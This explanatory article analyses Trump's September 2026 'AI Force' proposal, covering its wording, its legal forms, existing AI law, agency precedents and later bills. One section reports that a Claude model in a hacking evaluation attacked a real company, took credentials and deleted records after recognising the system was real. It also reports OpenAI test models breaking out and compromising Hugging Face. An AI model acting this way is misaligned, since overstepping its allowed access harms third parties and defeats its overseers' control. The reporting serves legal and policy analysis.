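# Trump's "AI Force" proposal of September 2026: its mission and reception

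## What did Trump announce on 19 September 2026?

On Saturday 19 September 2026, US President Donald Trump said in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform, that he was forming a body called the AI Force. He likened it to the Space Force, the branch of the US military that Congress created during his first term, and promised to appoint an AI "czar". He wrote that the government would help the artificial intelligence industry grow and would also look for "BAD", using existing criminal and civil law. He gave the new body no legal form, budget or place in the government. A task force with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Force, followed on 4 October.

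In the week before Trump's post, the heads of the largest AI companies had been calling for slower development of their own technology. During the campaign for the November midterm elections, many voters in both parties had also turned against data centres, the large computer halls used to train and run AI systems.

### The text of the post

*Trump announces creation of 'AI Force'* (Earle, 2026) first quotes a complaint from the post. Trump lists "Hoaxes" that he says the "Radical Left Dumocrats", meaning the Democratic Party, generated to destroy the country. The list includes Russia and Ukraine, global warming, his own two impeachments and transgender people in sport, and ends with "the decimation, or destruction, of AI". He adds that, as president, he "will not stand by and let this happen".

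Read literally, that last entry means that the destruction of AI is the hoax, and the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump establishes 'AI Force' to aid in artificial intelligence development* reported it in those terms. CBS News' *Trump vows to form "AI Force"* instead described the hoax as the fear that AI might become a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, and threaten human existence. Trump had called that fear a hoax earlier in the week, so the CBS reading is probably close to what he meant. The list also includes an accusation that Democrats were behind it all.

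Trump wrote of a "crazed Data Center attack" and of opponents "going straight at AI". He claimed that the backlash had largely failed, according to Ma (2026) in *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*.

Trump then promised the industry that the government would not "in any way hinder or stifle" its growth, and would instead "cherish it, help it, and watch over it, as it grows!" He added that "we will also be looking for BAD", which he thought the government could do "very easily" through "our already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System". "BAD" has no noun after it, so it could mean crimes that people commit with AI tools or misconduct by the companies that build them, which prosecutors would handle quite differently. ABC News' *Trump says he will form new 'AI Force'* (2026) took the sentence as an apparent rejection of new rules against misaligned AI, meaning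 systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend.

"For this purpose, I am forming the AI Force", Trump then wrote, "much like I did Space Force", which he called "a tremendous SUCCESS". It is unclear which purpose he meant. The aim mentioned just before is the search for "BAD", and ABC News took that to be the purpose. Ma likewise saw a hint of a law enforcement role. But *Trump floats 'AI Force' to boost industry* (Graham, 2026), a report for the military news site Defense One, put the other aim, helping the industry, first in its headline, as did The Jerusalem Post. The grammar favours ABC's reading, though the post is too loosely worded to define the new body's job.

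Trump said he would appoint the czar in the "near future" and wanted "High I.Q." people. Earle reports that he was already screening candidates. *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"* (Curi, 2026) describes an invitation to apply, which some people inside and outside the administration promptly took up.

Trump also predicted in the post that AI could eventually make up as much as 25% of US gross domestic product and matter more than the internet. Ma's account gives no date or source for the 25% figure. Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and the rest of the World", and said he intended to keep it that way. That line had some diplomatic weight because Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was due to meet the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, the next day, and Earle reported that AI would probably be on the agenda.

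### What Trump left open

Trump said little about what the AI Force would do, what budget it would have or where in the federal government it would sit, as Pantazi (2026) noted within hours in the Axios article *Trump wants a new AI czar and an "AI Force"*. He named no agency or leader for it and set no start date. In the passages that reporters quoted, he did not say whether the czar would run the Force or work alongside it.

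He also left open whether the AI Force would be military or civilian. The comparison with the Space Force suggests a military body, but the reference to the justice system suggests a civilian one, since the armed services do not ordinarily enforce civilian law. The Washington Post asked the White House which it would be and got no immediate response, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump to Form 'AI Force'* (2026). Axios and ABC News also asked for comment the same day and got no immediate reply.

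Silence on a Saturday afternoon proves little, but Curi's report two days later is stronger evidence. Her unnamed sources said the announcement had surprised Trump's own advisers, and she still treated a home in the Pentagon as uncertain. The post was therefore probably not based on a detailed plan, or at least not one that those advisers had seen.

The announcement had no legal form, which matters because a social media post creates nothing by itself. A president who wants federal agencies to act usually signs an executive order, a written instruction based on his existing powers under the Constitution or an act of Congress. In June, Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) described one such order, which directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.

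A military branch is an armed service, such as the Army or the Space Force, that Congress creates by law and that recruits, trains and equips its own members. ABC News pointed out that creating another branch would require further action from Congress.

Appointing a czar, by contrast, requires almost nothing, because "czar" is an informal title for a White House official who coordinates policy across agencies, and it carries no legal powers. When Trump was first considering an AI czar in November 2024, transition team sources told Axios that the job would involve coordinating federal policy on AI and the government's own use of it (*Scoop*, 2024). David Sacks, a technology investor, later held the post until March 2026.

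Appointing the czar was the only part of the announcement that Trump could clearly carry out alone and immediately. The AI Force might have needed only his signature, or it might have needed an act of Congress, depending on what he had in mind.

### The warnings of early September

Trump had been defending the AI industry for weeks before the post, at first against people living near its data centres. On 31 August he said that opponents of data centres would end up "backwards and poor", as The New Indian Express' *Trump attacks AI data centre critics* (2026) reported. Those opponents were complaining about rising electricity bills and noise, not the risk of human extinction.

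During the following fortnight, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, publicly resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards AI that improves itself. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, the research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, replied that Coxon was right about what many researchers at the two companies believe: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Pantazi reported that Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. This was his personal judgement, not a measurement, and he did not offer it as Anthropic's position. Still, it was hard to dismiss as an outsider's scare story, because he led the relevant research at a company that was preparing to sell its shares to the public.

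On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. He backed the call with one specific commitment, which was to give independent evaluators permanent access inside the company on the same terms as employees. Three rivals agreed with him about the pace:

- Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI
- Elon Musk, chief executive of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI
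- Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind

Altman said he worried that AI's capabilities might "get ahead of alignment and monitoring", ABC News reported. He also told Fortune that the leading laboratories might be close to announcing a pact.

The four had settled less than Ma suggests in writing that the industry's leaders "agreed to throttle back". The same article describes only a shared wish to slow down, a possible pact, and a promise from Amodei about access, which does not in itself slow anything. Even so, this was enough to prompt a lawsuit. On 18 September, the day before Trump announced that existing law could deal with "BAD", a group of AI subscribers used existing law to challenge a slowdown. They sued in a federal court in California, alleging that the companies had broken antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude, by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown. The plaintiffs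 objected to private agreements, but not to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption.

By 14 September, Trump had answered Amodei, also on Truth Social. He called the warnings a "HOAX" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". *Trump tells Americans not to 'kill the golden goose'* (2026) quotes the passage and reports that Trump named Amodei, alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and argued that China would gain most from a slowdown. Trump also wrote, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

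This argument is more about rivalry with China than about safety. If a slowdown in the United States lets China take the lead, the world may get the same dangerous systems a little later, from a government Americans trust less. That is a serious objection to the United States slowing down alone. Trump offered it alongside the claim that the danger is a hoax, but the objection does not support that claim. A person could believe both that AI might kill everyone and that a one-sided pause would not help.

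Two days later Sacks, who still co-chaired the president's council of science and technology advisers, made a calmer case against new rules. He told a Politico conference that any discussion of AI regulation should start from "the regulations that we already have", and said that many laws and agencies already cover AI. ABC News said Trump's post of 19 September echoed this argument, and the resemblance is close. On 14 September Trump had presented only himself as a safeguard. By the 19th he had added the courts and a new body, but he still opposed new rules.

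His account of who was behind the alarm does not fit these weeks well, because the chief executives of AI companies and their own staff had raised it. Democrats had increasingly called for the government to step in, but Pantazi describes a party without a common programme. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence permanently. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, in a campaign email the night before Trump's post, asked for strict safety standards and public oversight, and warned Congress against bailing out the technology companies if an "AI bubble" burst. Curi explains the president's framing as an attempt to move the debate from safety to the economy, where he could point to a multitrillion-dollar building programme and dismiss advocates of a slowdown as "doomers".

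### The polls of that week

Pantazi reported figures from three polls published in the week of the announcement. The New York Times and Siena surveyed 1,503 likely voters and found that 61% opposed building data centres to power AI, including 75% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans. The polling firm Public First, working with Politico, found that 63% of US adults saw "at least a moderate risk" of advanced AI eventually wiping out humanity. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 53% of people were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment.

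Pantazi gives a sample size only for the first of these and does not quote the questions, whose wording could matter a good deal. A separate survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked about a new data centre in the respondent's own community. It also found 61% opposed, but Republican opposition was 54%, seven points higher than in the Times poll. The gap may mean little because the two surveys reached different groups of people, but it is consistent with some Republicans liking data centres in general and not wanting to live beside one.

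Either way, close to half of Republicans or more opposed building data centers seven weeks before the midterms, which contradicts Trump's description of the "Data Center attack" as a Democratic hoax. The Times poll did find a 28-point gap between the parties in how widespread the opposition was.

Politico's 63% figure covers everyone who saw "at least a moderate risk", from people who think catastrophe likely to people who think it merely worth worrying about, and "eventually" sets no deadline. It would presumably include somebody who put the chance above 10%, as Hubinger does, and somebody who was uneasy about AI but had never put a number on it. The poll is decent evidence that most American adults did not regard the danger as a hoax. It is much weaker evidence of what they wanted done, since a respondent could see a moderate risk of extinction and still agree with Trump that slowing down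 would only help China.

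## Can one body both promote AI and police it?

Trump promised that the government would "cherish" and "help" the AI industry, and then that it would be "looking for BAD". A government body would do those two jobs in quite different ways.

Trump's promise to "watch over" the industry could mean either helping it or policing it. Helping it would mostly mean clearing obstacles. Officials would speed up permits for data centres and power lines, find buyers for American AI at home and abroad, and argue the companies' case within government. They would measure their success by investment and computing capacity. Looking for "BAD" would require investigators, engineers who can read an AI system's logs, and lawyers who can build a case. It would also require the power to issue subpoenas, which force companies to hand over records. Congress, not the president, decides which agencies have that power.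 Without it, the AI Force would have depended on tips, on what companies volunteered, and on the Justice Department, whose prosecutors bring federal charges.

Whether promoting AI conflicts with policing it depends on whom the officials would investigate. If they pursued criminals who use AI, the AI companies would be natural allies, as banks are in fraud cases. If they pursued the companies, they would be policing the same firms whose growth they were supposed to promote.

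Trump's earlier policy leaned towards policing criminals who use AI. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, under the heading "Protection Against Criminal Actors". The order already combined promotion with policing, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes its "dual goals" of innovation and security. But the order spread the work over several departments and left prosecution with the Attorney General.

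### How existing law reaches AI

Much of the law Trump had in mind applies to AI without amendment. The June order names three federal crimes: identity fraud, wire fraud and computer intrusion. Wire fraud is a scheme to get money by deception over electronic communications. A swindler who phones a pensioner and poses as a grandson to get money commits it whether he clones the grandson's voice with AI or imitates it himself.

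The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", of never testing whether the product was as good as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer protection laws. Also in 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which had sold AI to hospitals, over its claims about the product's accuracy.

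People who suffer a loss can also sue for damages, usually by arguing that a company was negligent, sold a defective product or broke a contract. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue such claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies after her son's suicide. But not all private suits favour caution. The AI subscribers who sued in September were trying to stop a slowdown. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, still warned, according to Ma, that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety.

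Nearly all of these cases begin with an injury, though the Federal Trade Commission may act when a practice is *likely* to cause substantial injury, and it can order companies to answer questions about their products. A judge can also forbid conduct that is about to cause harm. But none of this gives a federal official a general right to test a model before its release, or obliges a developer to run any tests. With a risk of the kind Hubinger described, nobody has a loss to sue over unless the catastrophe happens, and by then a damages claim is not much use.

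The June order provides only for voluntary review before release. Developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and the order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Congressional Research Service noted that such a scheme could leave gaps if major developers declined to join, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review was too short to find problems.

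The government did use one existing power, export controls, to take models away from the public. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department temporarily applied these controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to withdraw them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, then waited until July for approval of a wider release. Adam Conner describes this sequence in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and argues that the president took control of releases without explicit authority from Congress.

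So the government could stop a model, but it had no published standard for deciding when. In the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), a group of senators asked for the process and criteria that officials use to restrict a model. The episode also fits badly with Trump's later promise not to "in any way hinder" the industry.

### An AI agent inside a real company

Misconduct by a company's own AI system is a harder test of existing law than fraud by a person who uses one. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests of their hacking skills. In September, it reported a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

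The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the outside firm whose test environment Anthropic was using, knew about it.

In one of these exercises, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional target, so it found the real company and attacked it. It took passwords and other credentials, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to the September report, the model also deleted records. In all four runs of this exercise, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on.

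This would certainly be a crime if a person had knowingly done it, as the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) wrote of such intrusions in general. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes "whoever" *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and obtains information from it. There was plainly access here without the victim company's authorisation, but it is difficult to find a defendant who intended it.

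Claude itself cannot be the defendant. On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose browser has an agent that can shop for customers. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the judges read "whoever" to mean a person and treated the agent as a tool "however advanced". They concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's site, because the requests came from the customer's own browser.

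Anthropic has no such customer. Claude was working in a test that Anthropic had commissioned, and it contacted the victim's servers directly. The Ninth Circuit left that kind of arrangement undecided, so a prosecutor could argue that Claude's access was the access of whoever ran the test, which might be Anthropic, its employees or Irregular. But on the facts Anthropic has disclosed, the employees meant to attack a fictional company on a sealed network, not a real company's computers, so a charge of intentional access looks weak.

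Another part of the Act seems at first to offer a way round this, because it covers a person who "recklessly causes damage". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could fall under it by switching off a capable model's safeguards and running the model connected to outside networks. They mainly had in mind an OpenAI test in July, when models with reduced safeguards broke out through a flaw in connecting software and compromised the AI company Hugging Face. The legal news site Above the Law went further in *OpenAI's New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own*, saying that OpenAI's own announcement showed every element of the crime.

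But the recklessness rule applies only to the damage, and the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Cohen and colleagues rely partly on the case of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread through university, government and military computers, and whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 1991. Morris had deliberately released his program onto a live network. Anthropic's staff thought they were working in a closed network, and even OpenAI, which knew about its link to the outside, did not set out to enter Hugging Face's servers. Cohen and colleagues say that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion. A judge could still take a broader view, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling, published the day after their article, suggests some reluctance to extend the Act.

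In its September report, Anthropic uses "recklessness" to mean a model's willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. The company is describing Claude's behaviour, not admitting to recklessness of its own. But a developer that has published evidence of such behaviour in its models would find it harder to call a second accident unforeseeable.

The victim could sue under the same Act, but it would have to prove the same violation, and the Act rules out claims for negligent software design. An ordinary negligence claim against Anthropic or Irregular looks more promising, because it requires only a careless act that caused a loss. The July report would help the plaintiff, because in it Anthropic lists precautions that might have prevented the intrusions, such as checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran. The parties would fight over damages,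 since many state courts do not allow negligence claims for purely financial losses, and it is debatable whether deleted records count as damaged property.

All of this assumes that the victim knows about the intrusion. Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third when it published its report. Anthropic found these intrusions by reviewing 141,006 test runs after OpenAI had disclosed its own case, but it missed a fourth, which dated from January and came to light only in August. Even a victim that knows may choose not to sue. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had no plans to do so, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. In this example criminal law has no obvious defendant and a civil case depends on the AI company reporting itself, although Trump thought that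 the existing system could deal with "BAD" very easily.

### The argument over new rules

The administration's main argument for relying on existing law is that more regulation could slow the industry's growth. Vice President JD Vance warned at an international AI summit in February 2025 that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", as Fox News reported. Trump's order of December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes a policy of removing barriers to American leadership in AI. Sacks's point that many laws and agencies already cover the field supports the same argument. If courts can already punish fraud and compensate victims, a new licence mainly adds delay, which may hurt a small company more than a large one.

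Distrust of the people in charge is a better argument than growth for punishing companies after the event instead of requiring permission first. Courts demand evidence, hear both sides and usually give their reasons in public. An official who can hold back a model may do none of that. Conner, a critic at the Center for American Progress, warns that a president could block one company's release while letting through a competitor in which his family had invested. His warning lends some support to this argument, but he does not share the administration's conclusion. He wants Congress to write a law with judicial review.

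A coalition of advocacy groups made the opposing case three days before Trump's post. In a letter to Senate leaders dated 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies and others asked for binding safety standards set by the government, compulsory independent audits and more examination of models before deployment. They complained that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether the companies keep their own commitments.

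The intrusions support that complaint, but they also show how hard it is to design a useful test. Anthropic says its checks before release did not reveal misalignment this severe, and a similar check required by law might have missed it too. An independent inspection of the test environment would have been more likely to find the problem, because an open internet connection is much easier to detect than a disposition in a model.

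The administration was also trying to shrink part of the existing law it relied on. The December 2025 order directed the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. California had passed one of the few American AI laws that apply before anyone is hurt. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Common Dreams quoted Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, telling The New York Times that a president cannot override state laws by executive order. He is right that the order alone cannot do this, but the task force could still ask judges to strike laws down. Some Republicans also objected to overriding the states, which Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida had called a "subsidy to Big Tech".

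### Two agencies that had both jobs

Trump compared the AI Force to the Space Force, which has no private industry to police. Two civilian agencies are a closer analogy for a body that would both promote AI and police it.

In 1954 Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power and to protect the public from it. The commission licensed the reactors it wanted companies to build. By the early 1970s critics thought it was too close to the industry, and some of its own safety researchers testified at public hearings that they doubted its standards for emergency cooling. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave licensing and safety to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and development to a separate agency.

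The split removed the conflict from the regulator's mandate, but it did not guarantee safety or settle how strict the regulator should be. In 1979, under the new commission, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. Supporters of nuclear power later complained that an agency with no stake in building reactors had every reason to reject them. In 2024 Congress told the commission to revise its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. Trump's supporters could fairly cite that history against an AI regulator concerned only with safety.

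The Federal Aviation Administration is a less clear-cut case: from 1958 it had to promote civil aviation as well as regulate its safety. In May 1996 a ValuJet airliner crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board, and critics asked whether the agency had been too lenient with a growing low-cost airline. That autumn Congress narrowed the promotional mandate and made safety the highest priority. The agency still had to encourage the development of aviation, however. The legislators who settled the final text were mainly responding to a public perception of conflict, and they wrote that they did not expect the agency's organisation or functions to change.

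Changing the agency's mandate was not enough to make it independent of the industry. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, House investigators found that the agency had delegated too much of the safety certification to Boeing's own employees. It depended on Boeing for expertise, and changing what its mandate said about promotion could not fix that. An AI regulator would probably face the same problem, because most of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that make them.

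These precedents do not rule out one body doing both jobs. The aviation agency oversaw a large fall in accident rates while it had both. But it could ground aircraft, and the Atomic Energy Commission could refuse licences, while Trump announced no comparable power for the AI Force. With a mission to promote AI and no such power, it would have been in a weaker position to police the industry than either agency was before Congress intervened. It could have worked well enough against fraudsters who use AI, but to police the developers themselves it would have needed powers from Congress and, preferably, a separate chain of command for its investigators.

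### The bills of December 2026

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on the most advanced AI, none of which had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in how much the regulator would do itself:

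- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers, but sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let officials limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

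The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act is the most relevant to the Anthropic case. A company whose database Claude had entered would no longer need to show that anyone at Anthropic intended it. The company would still need to find out that Claude had entered, and an earlier version of the FRONTIER Act, from July, could have helped with that. Developers would have had to report critical safety incidents to the regulator within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of incident did not require any harm to have occurred, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation per day, which state attorneys general could also have enforced if they chose to take part.

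That July version would also have required Congress's audit office to report each year on whether the testers were still independent of the companies. This is a sensible precaution after the Boeing case, particularly if the developers pay for the testing.

The bills would not remove the double mandate altogether. The Commerce Department exists largely to promote American business, so the new regulator would answer to a secretary who also wants AI companies to grow. But its duties and powers would be written into law, and a court could enforce them. The regulator would also take time to build. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

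## Could the AI Force be a military branch like the Space Force?

The AI Force could have become a military branch only if Congress had passed a law to create it. The law establishing the Space Force came 18 months after Trump publicly ordered its creation, even though that branch began with a large existing organisation that needed little more than a new name. No such organisation existed for AI. Trump could have set up some other kind of military AI body much faster.

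### How the Space Force came about

The House of Representatives voted for a separate space service before Trump proposed the Space Force. Its 2017 defence bill would have created a "Space Corps" inside the Department of the Air Force, but the Pentagon objected and the final law left it out. Before the Space Force, the United States had last created an armed service in 1947, the Air Force, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump is Establishing America's Space Force*, archived by the American Presidency Project.

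On 18 June 2018, at a meeting of the National Space Council, Trump directed the Pentagon to "immediately begin the process necessary" to establish a sixth military branch. He said it would be "separate but equal" and asked General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to carry out the order. Space.com's *Trump: 'We Are Going to Have the Space Force'* (2018) reported that Trump had mentioned the idea at four earlier events and that Pentagon officials knew the order was coming. The AI Force, by contrast, surprised his advisers. Trump also wrote in 2026 that he was "forming" the new body, whereas in 2018 he had ordered the start of a process.

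By August 2018 the Pentagon had identified five steps it could take immediately, which a White House fact sheet lists. None of them would create a military branch. The Pentagon could speed up work on space technology, start a Space Development Agency to build and field new systems, gather its specialists into a Space Operations Force, set up civilian oversight, and create a Space Command to plan and direct operations.

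Trump signed Space Policy Directive-4, *Establishment of the United States Space Force*, on 19 February 2019. It directed the defence secretary to draft a law and propose a budget for the 2020 financial year. The trade site SpacePolicyOnline noted in its introduction to *Text of Space Policy Directive-4 (SPD-4)* that the directive did not itself create the Space Force, because only Congress could.

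Trump had also retreated from "separate but equal". The directive placed the Space Force inside the Department of the Air Force, much as the Marine Corps sits inside the Department of the Navy, and left the creation of a separate department to later legislation. It excluded NASA, the weather agency NOAA, the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the country's spy satellites, and all other non-military space organisations. An AI Force built on the same plan would have handled the armed forces' own AI and had little to do with data centres, chatbots or the growth of the industry, which were the main subjects of Trump's post.

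Drafting the law was itself a large job. The Pentagon's proposal, which the think tank CSIS has published, covered the transfer of people and property, civilian staff, decorations and a seat on the Joint Chiefs. It also listed amendments to nine titles of the United States Code to adjust them for a sixth service, including the titles on crimes, military pay, veterans' benefits and public contracts.

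Congress created the Space Force in December 2019 through the annual defence authorisation act. Democrats, who controlled the House by then, accepted it in exchange for twelve weeks of paid parental leave for federal civilian employees. Trump signed the act on 20 December.

The act, as reproduced by Justia, created the United States Space Force mostly by renaming Air Force Space Command, which dated from 1982. The Secretary of the Air Force would choose which Air Force members to assign to the new service, and the act authorised no additional military positions for the purpose. Trump's directive had called for space personnel from every service and a new under secretary for space, but the act drew only on the Air Force and did not create that post.

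The renaming also applied to lower-level units the same day. Chiles explains in *14th Air Force Redesignated as Space Operations Command* that the staff of the 14th Air Force were assigned to Space Operations Command, part of the Space Force, "by virtue of the redesignation action".

Air Force Secretary Barbara Barrett said the Space Force would immediately absorb all members of Air Force Space Command, according to the Department of Defense. SpacePolicyOnline's *U.S. Space Force is Now a Reality* gives an official estimate of about 16,000 active-duty and civilian staff on the first day. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space Force Established as Trump Signs NDAA* reports that about 3,400 officers and 6,200 enlisted members could choose to join, which would leave roughly 6,400 civilians. Another 10,000 or so people from the old command, including contractors, stayed with the Air Force for the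 time being. The eligible officers and enlisted members also remained legally in the Air Force until they transferred, a process that continued beyond 2020.

For 2020 the Pentagon asked for $72.4 million to set up a Space Force headquarters, and Congress provided $40 million. The request for 2021 was $15.4 billion, but nearly all of that was money for satellites, launches and staff that the Air Force would otherwise have requested. The Pentagon had estimated that a separate service would add less than $2 billion in costs over five years. The Space Force was cheap and quick to set up by the standards of a new armed service because most of its people and programmes already existed and worked together.

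### What a president can do without Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to raise armies and to make rules for the armed forces, so a president cannot create a service by order. But before Congress passed the law creating the Space Force, Trump's Pentagon used existing powers to create two other space bodies. Patrick Shanahan, the acting defence secretary, set up the Space Development Agency in March 2019. That August, his successor established Space Command, with forces from all the services, eight months after Trump ordered it.

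Space Command and the Space Force are easy to confuse, especially since General Jay Raymond led both at first. The Space Force is a military branch that recruits, trains and equips people, while Space Command is a combatant command, a headquarters that directs operations using people from the branches. A president can create a combatant command through the defence secretary and notify Congress afterwards.

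A defence agency may be a more useful precedent. The defence secretary can create one to provide a service that several branches share, and AI tools would roughly fit that description. Such an agency can become very large. President Harry Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, with a classified memorandum in 1952, and Congress did not pass a law on its staffing until 1959. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump Announces New "AI Force"*, raised the possibility that Trump had something like the NSA in mind.

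Trump had five plausible forms to choose from in September 2026:

| Form | Legal basis | Money | Staff | Power over private companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military branch | Act of Congress | Its own appropriations | Recruits and trains its own members | Contracts only, unless Congress adds more |
| Combatant command | President's order, through the defence secretary | Mostly the branches' budgets | On loan from the branches | Contracts only |
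| Defence agency | Defence secretary's order or act of Congress | Defence budget | Civilian employees and officers on assignment | Contracts only, unless Congress adds more |
| White House office | Executive order or act of Congress | White House funds at first | Small, often on loan from agencies | None of its own |
| Task force | President's order or memorandum | Member agencies' budgets | On loan from member agencies | Whatever its member agencies already have |

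A president could have opened a White House AI Force within weeks without Congress, but to hire staff and spend money of its own, it would eventually have needed lawmakers' approval. Under federal law, an agency that has existed for more than a year, including one created by executive order, cannot use general funds to pay its expenses unless Congress specifically approves.

None of the five would have brought new authority over AI companies. The Pentagon mostly deals with them as a customer. In its fact sheet on a June 2026 directive, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the White House offered partnerships to "willing private-sector companies". A large customer can demand a lot, and some in the industry feared that the Pentagon would try to dominate it. But a company that does not want the contract can usually refuse the conditions. A task force would have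 had more reach if it included the Justice and Commerce Departments, because each could bring its existing legal powers.

A military branch looks like the worst choice for pursuing "BAD" through the courts. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 forbids using the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force or Space Force to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Space Force officers cannot investigate a satellite company for fraud, so an AI Force on the same model could not have investigated a chatbot company.

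The Coast Guard is the one exception among the existing branches. It is an armed service, but it sits in the Department of Homeland Security and has police powers. Its crews board ships and arrest smugglers, and its inspectors check that commercial vessels are safe to sail. It also keeps shipping channels open, which helps the industry it inspects. If Trump wanted a uniformed service that would both help an industry and police it, the Coast Guard was a better model than the Space Force. But Congress gave the Coast Guard its police powers through a long series of statutes, and Trump had just said that existing law was enough.

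### How the specialist press covered the idea

Three sister publications ran Edward Graham's article on the announcement within a day. Nextgov, which covers government technology, published it on the evening of Monday 21 September as *Trump floats creating an 'AI Force'*, with a summary that called the Space Force a military service branch. About three hours later, Defense One ran it under the headline about boosting industry and replaced the summary with Trump's words about cherishing AI and looking for "BAD". Government Executive, read mostly by federal managers, ran it around noon on Tuesday as *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?* and stressed the lack of detail about mission and authority.

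Editors usually choose headlines to suit their readers, so the differences are weak evidence of Graham's own view. Still, the military publication was the one that led with industry, so its editors evidently did not consider a seventh armed service the main news.

Klippenstein, an independent journalist who covers national security, thought the AI Force could be a military branch. His article of 25 September called the "proposed AI military branch" the most overlooked story of the week. Trump had not said that the AI Force would be a branch, however, and Klippenstein went on to ask whether it might be a command or an agency. He was impatient with people who pointed out that a branch needs a law and a budget. In his view, Washington does not work that way, and a consensus had quickly formed that "some kind of military entity" should take over.

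He has a point about the law, since Truman's memorandum and the early space bodies show that a large military organisation can start work before Congress writes a statute for it. There is less evidence of a consensus, because none of the people he quotes calls for a new branch. One is a congressman who praises the idea of a czar, another is a White House official who wants the White House to coordinate, and a third is an industry representative worried about the Pentagon.

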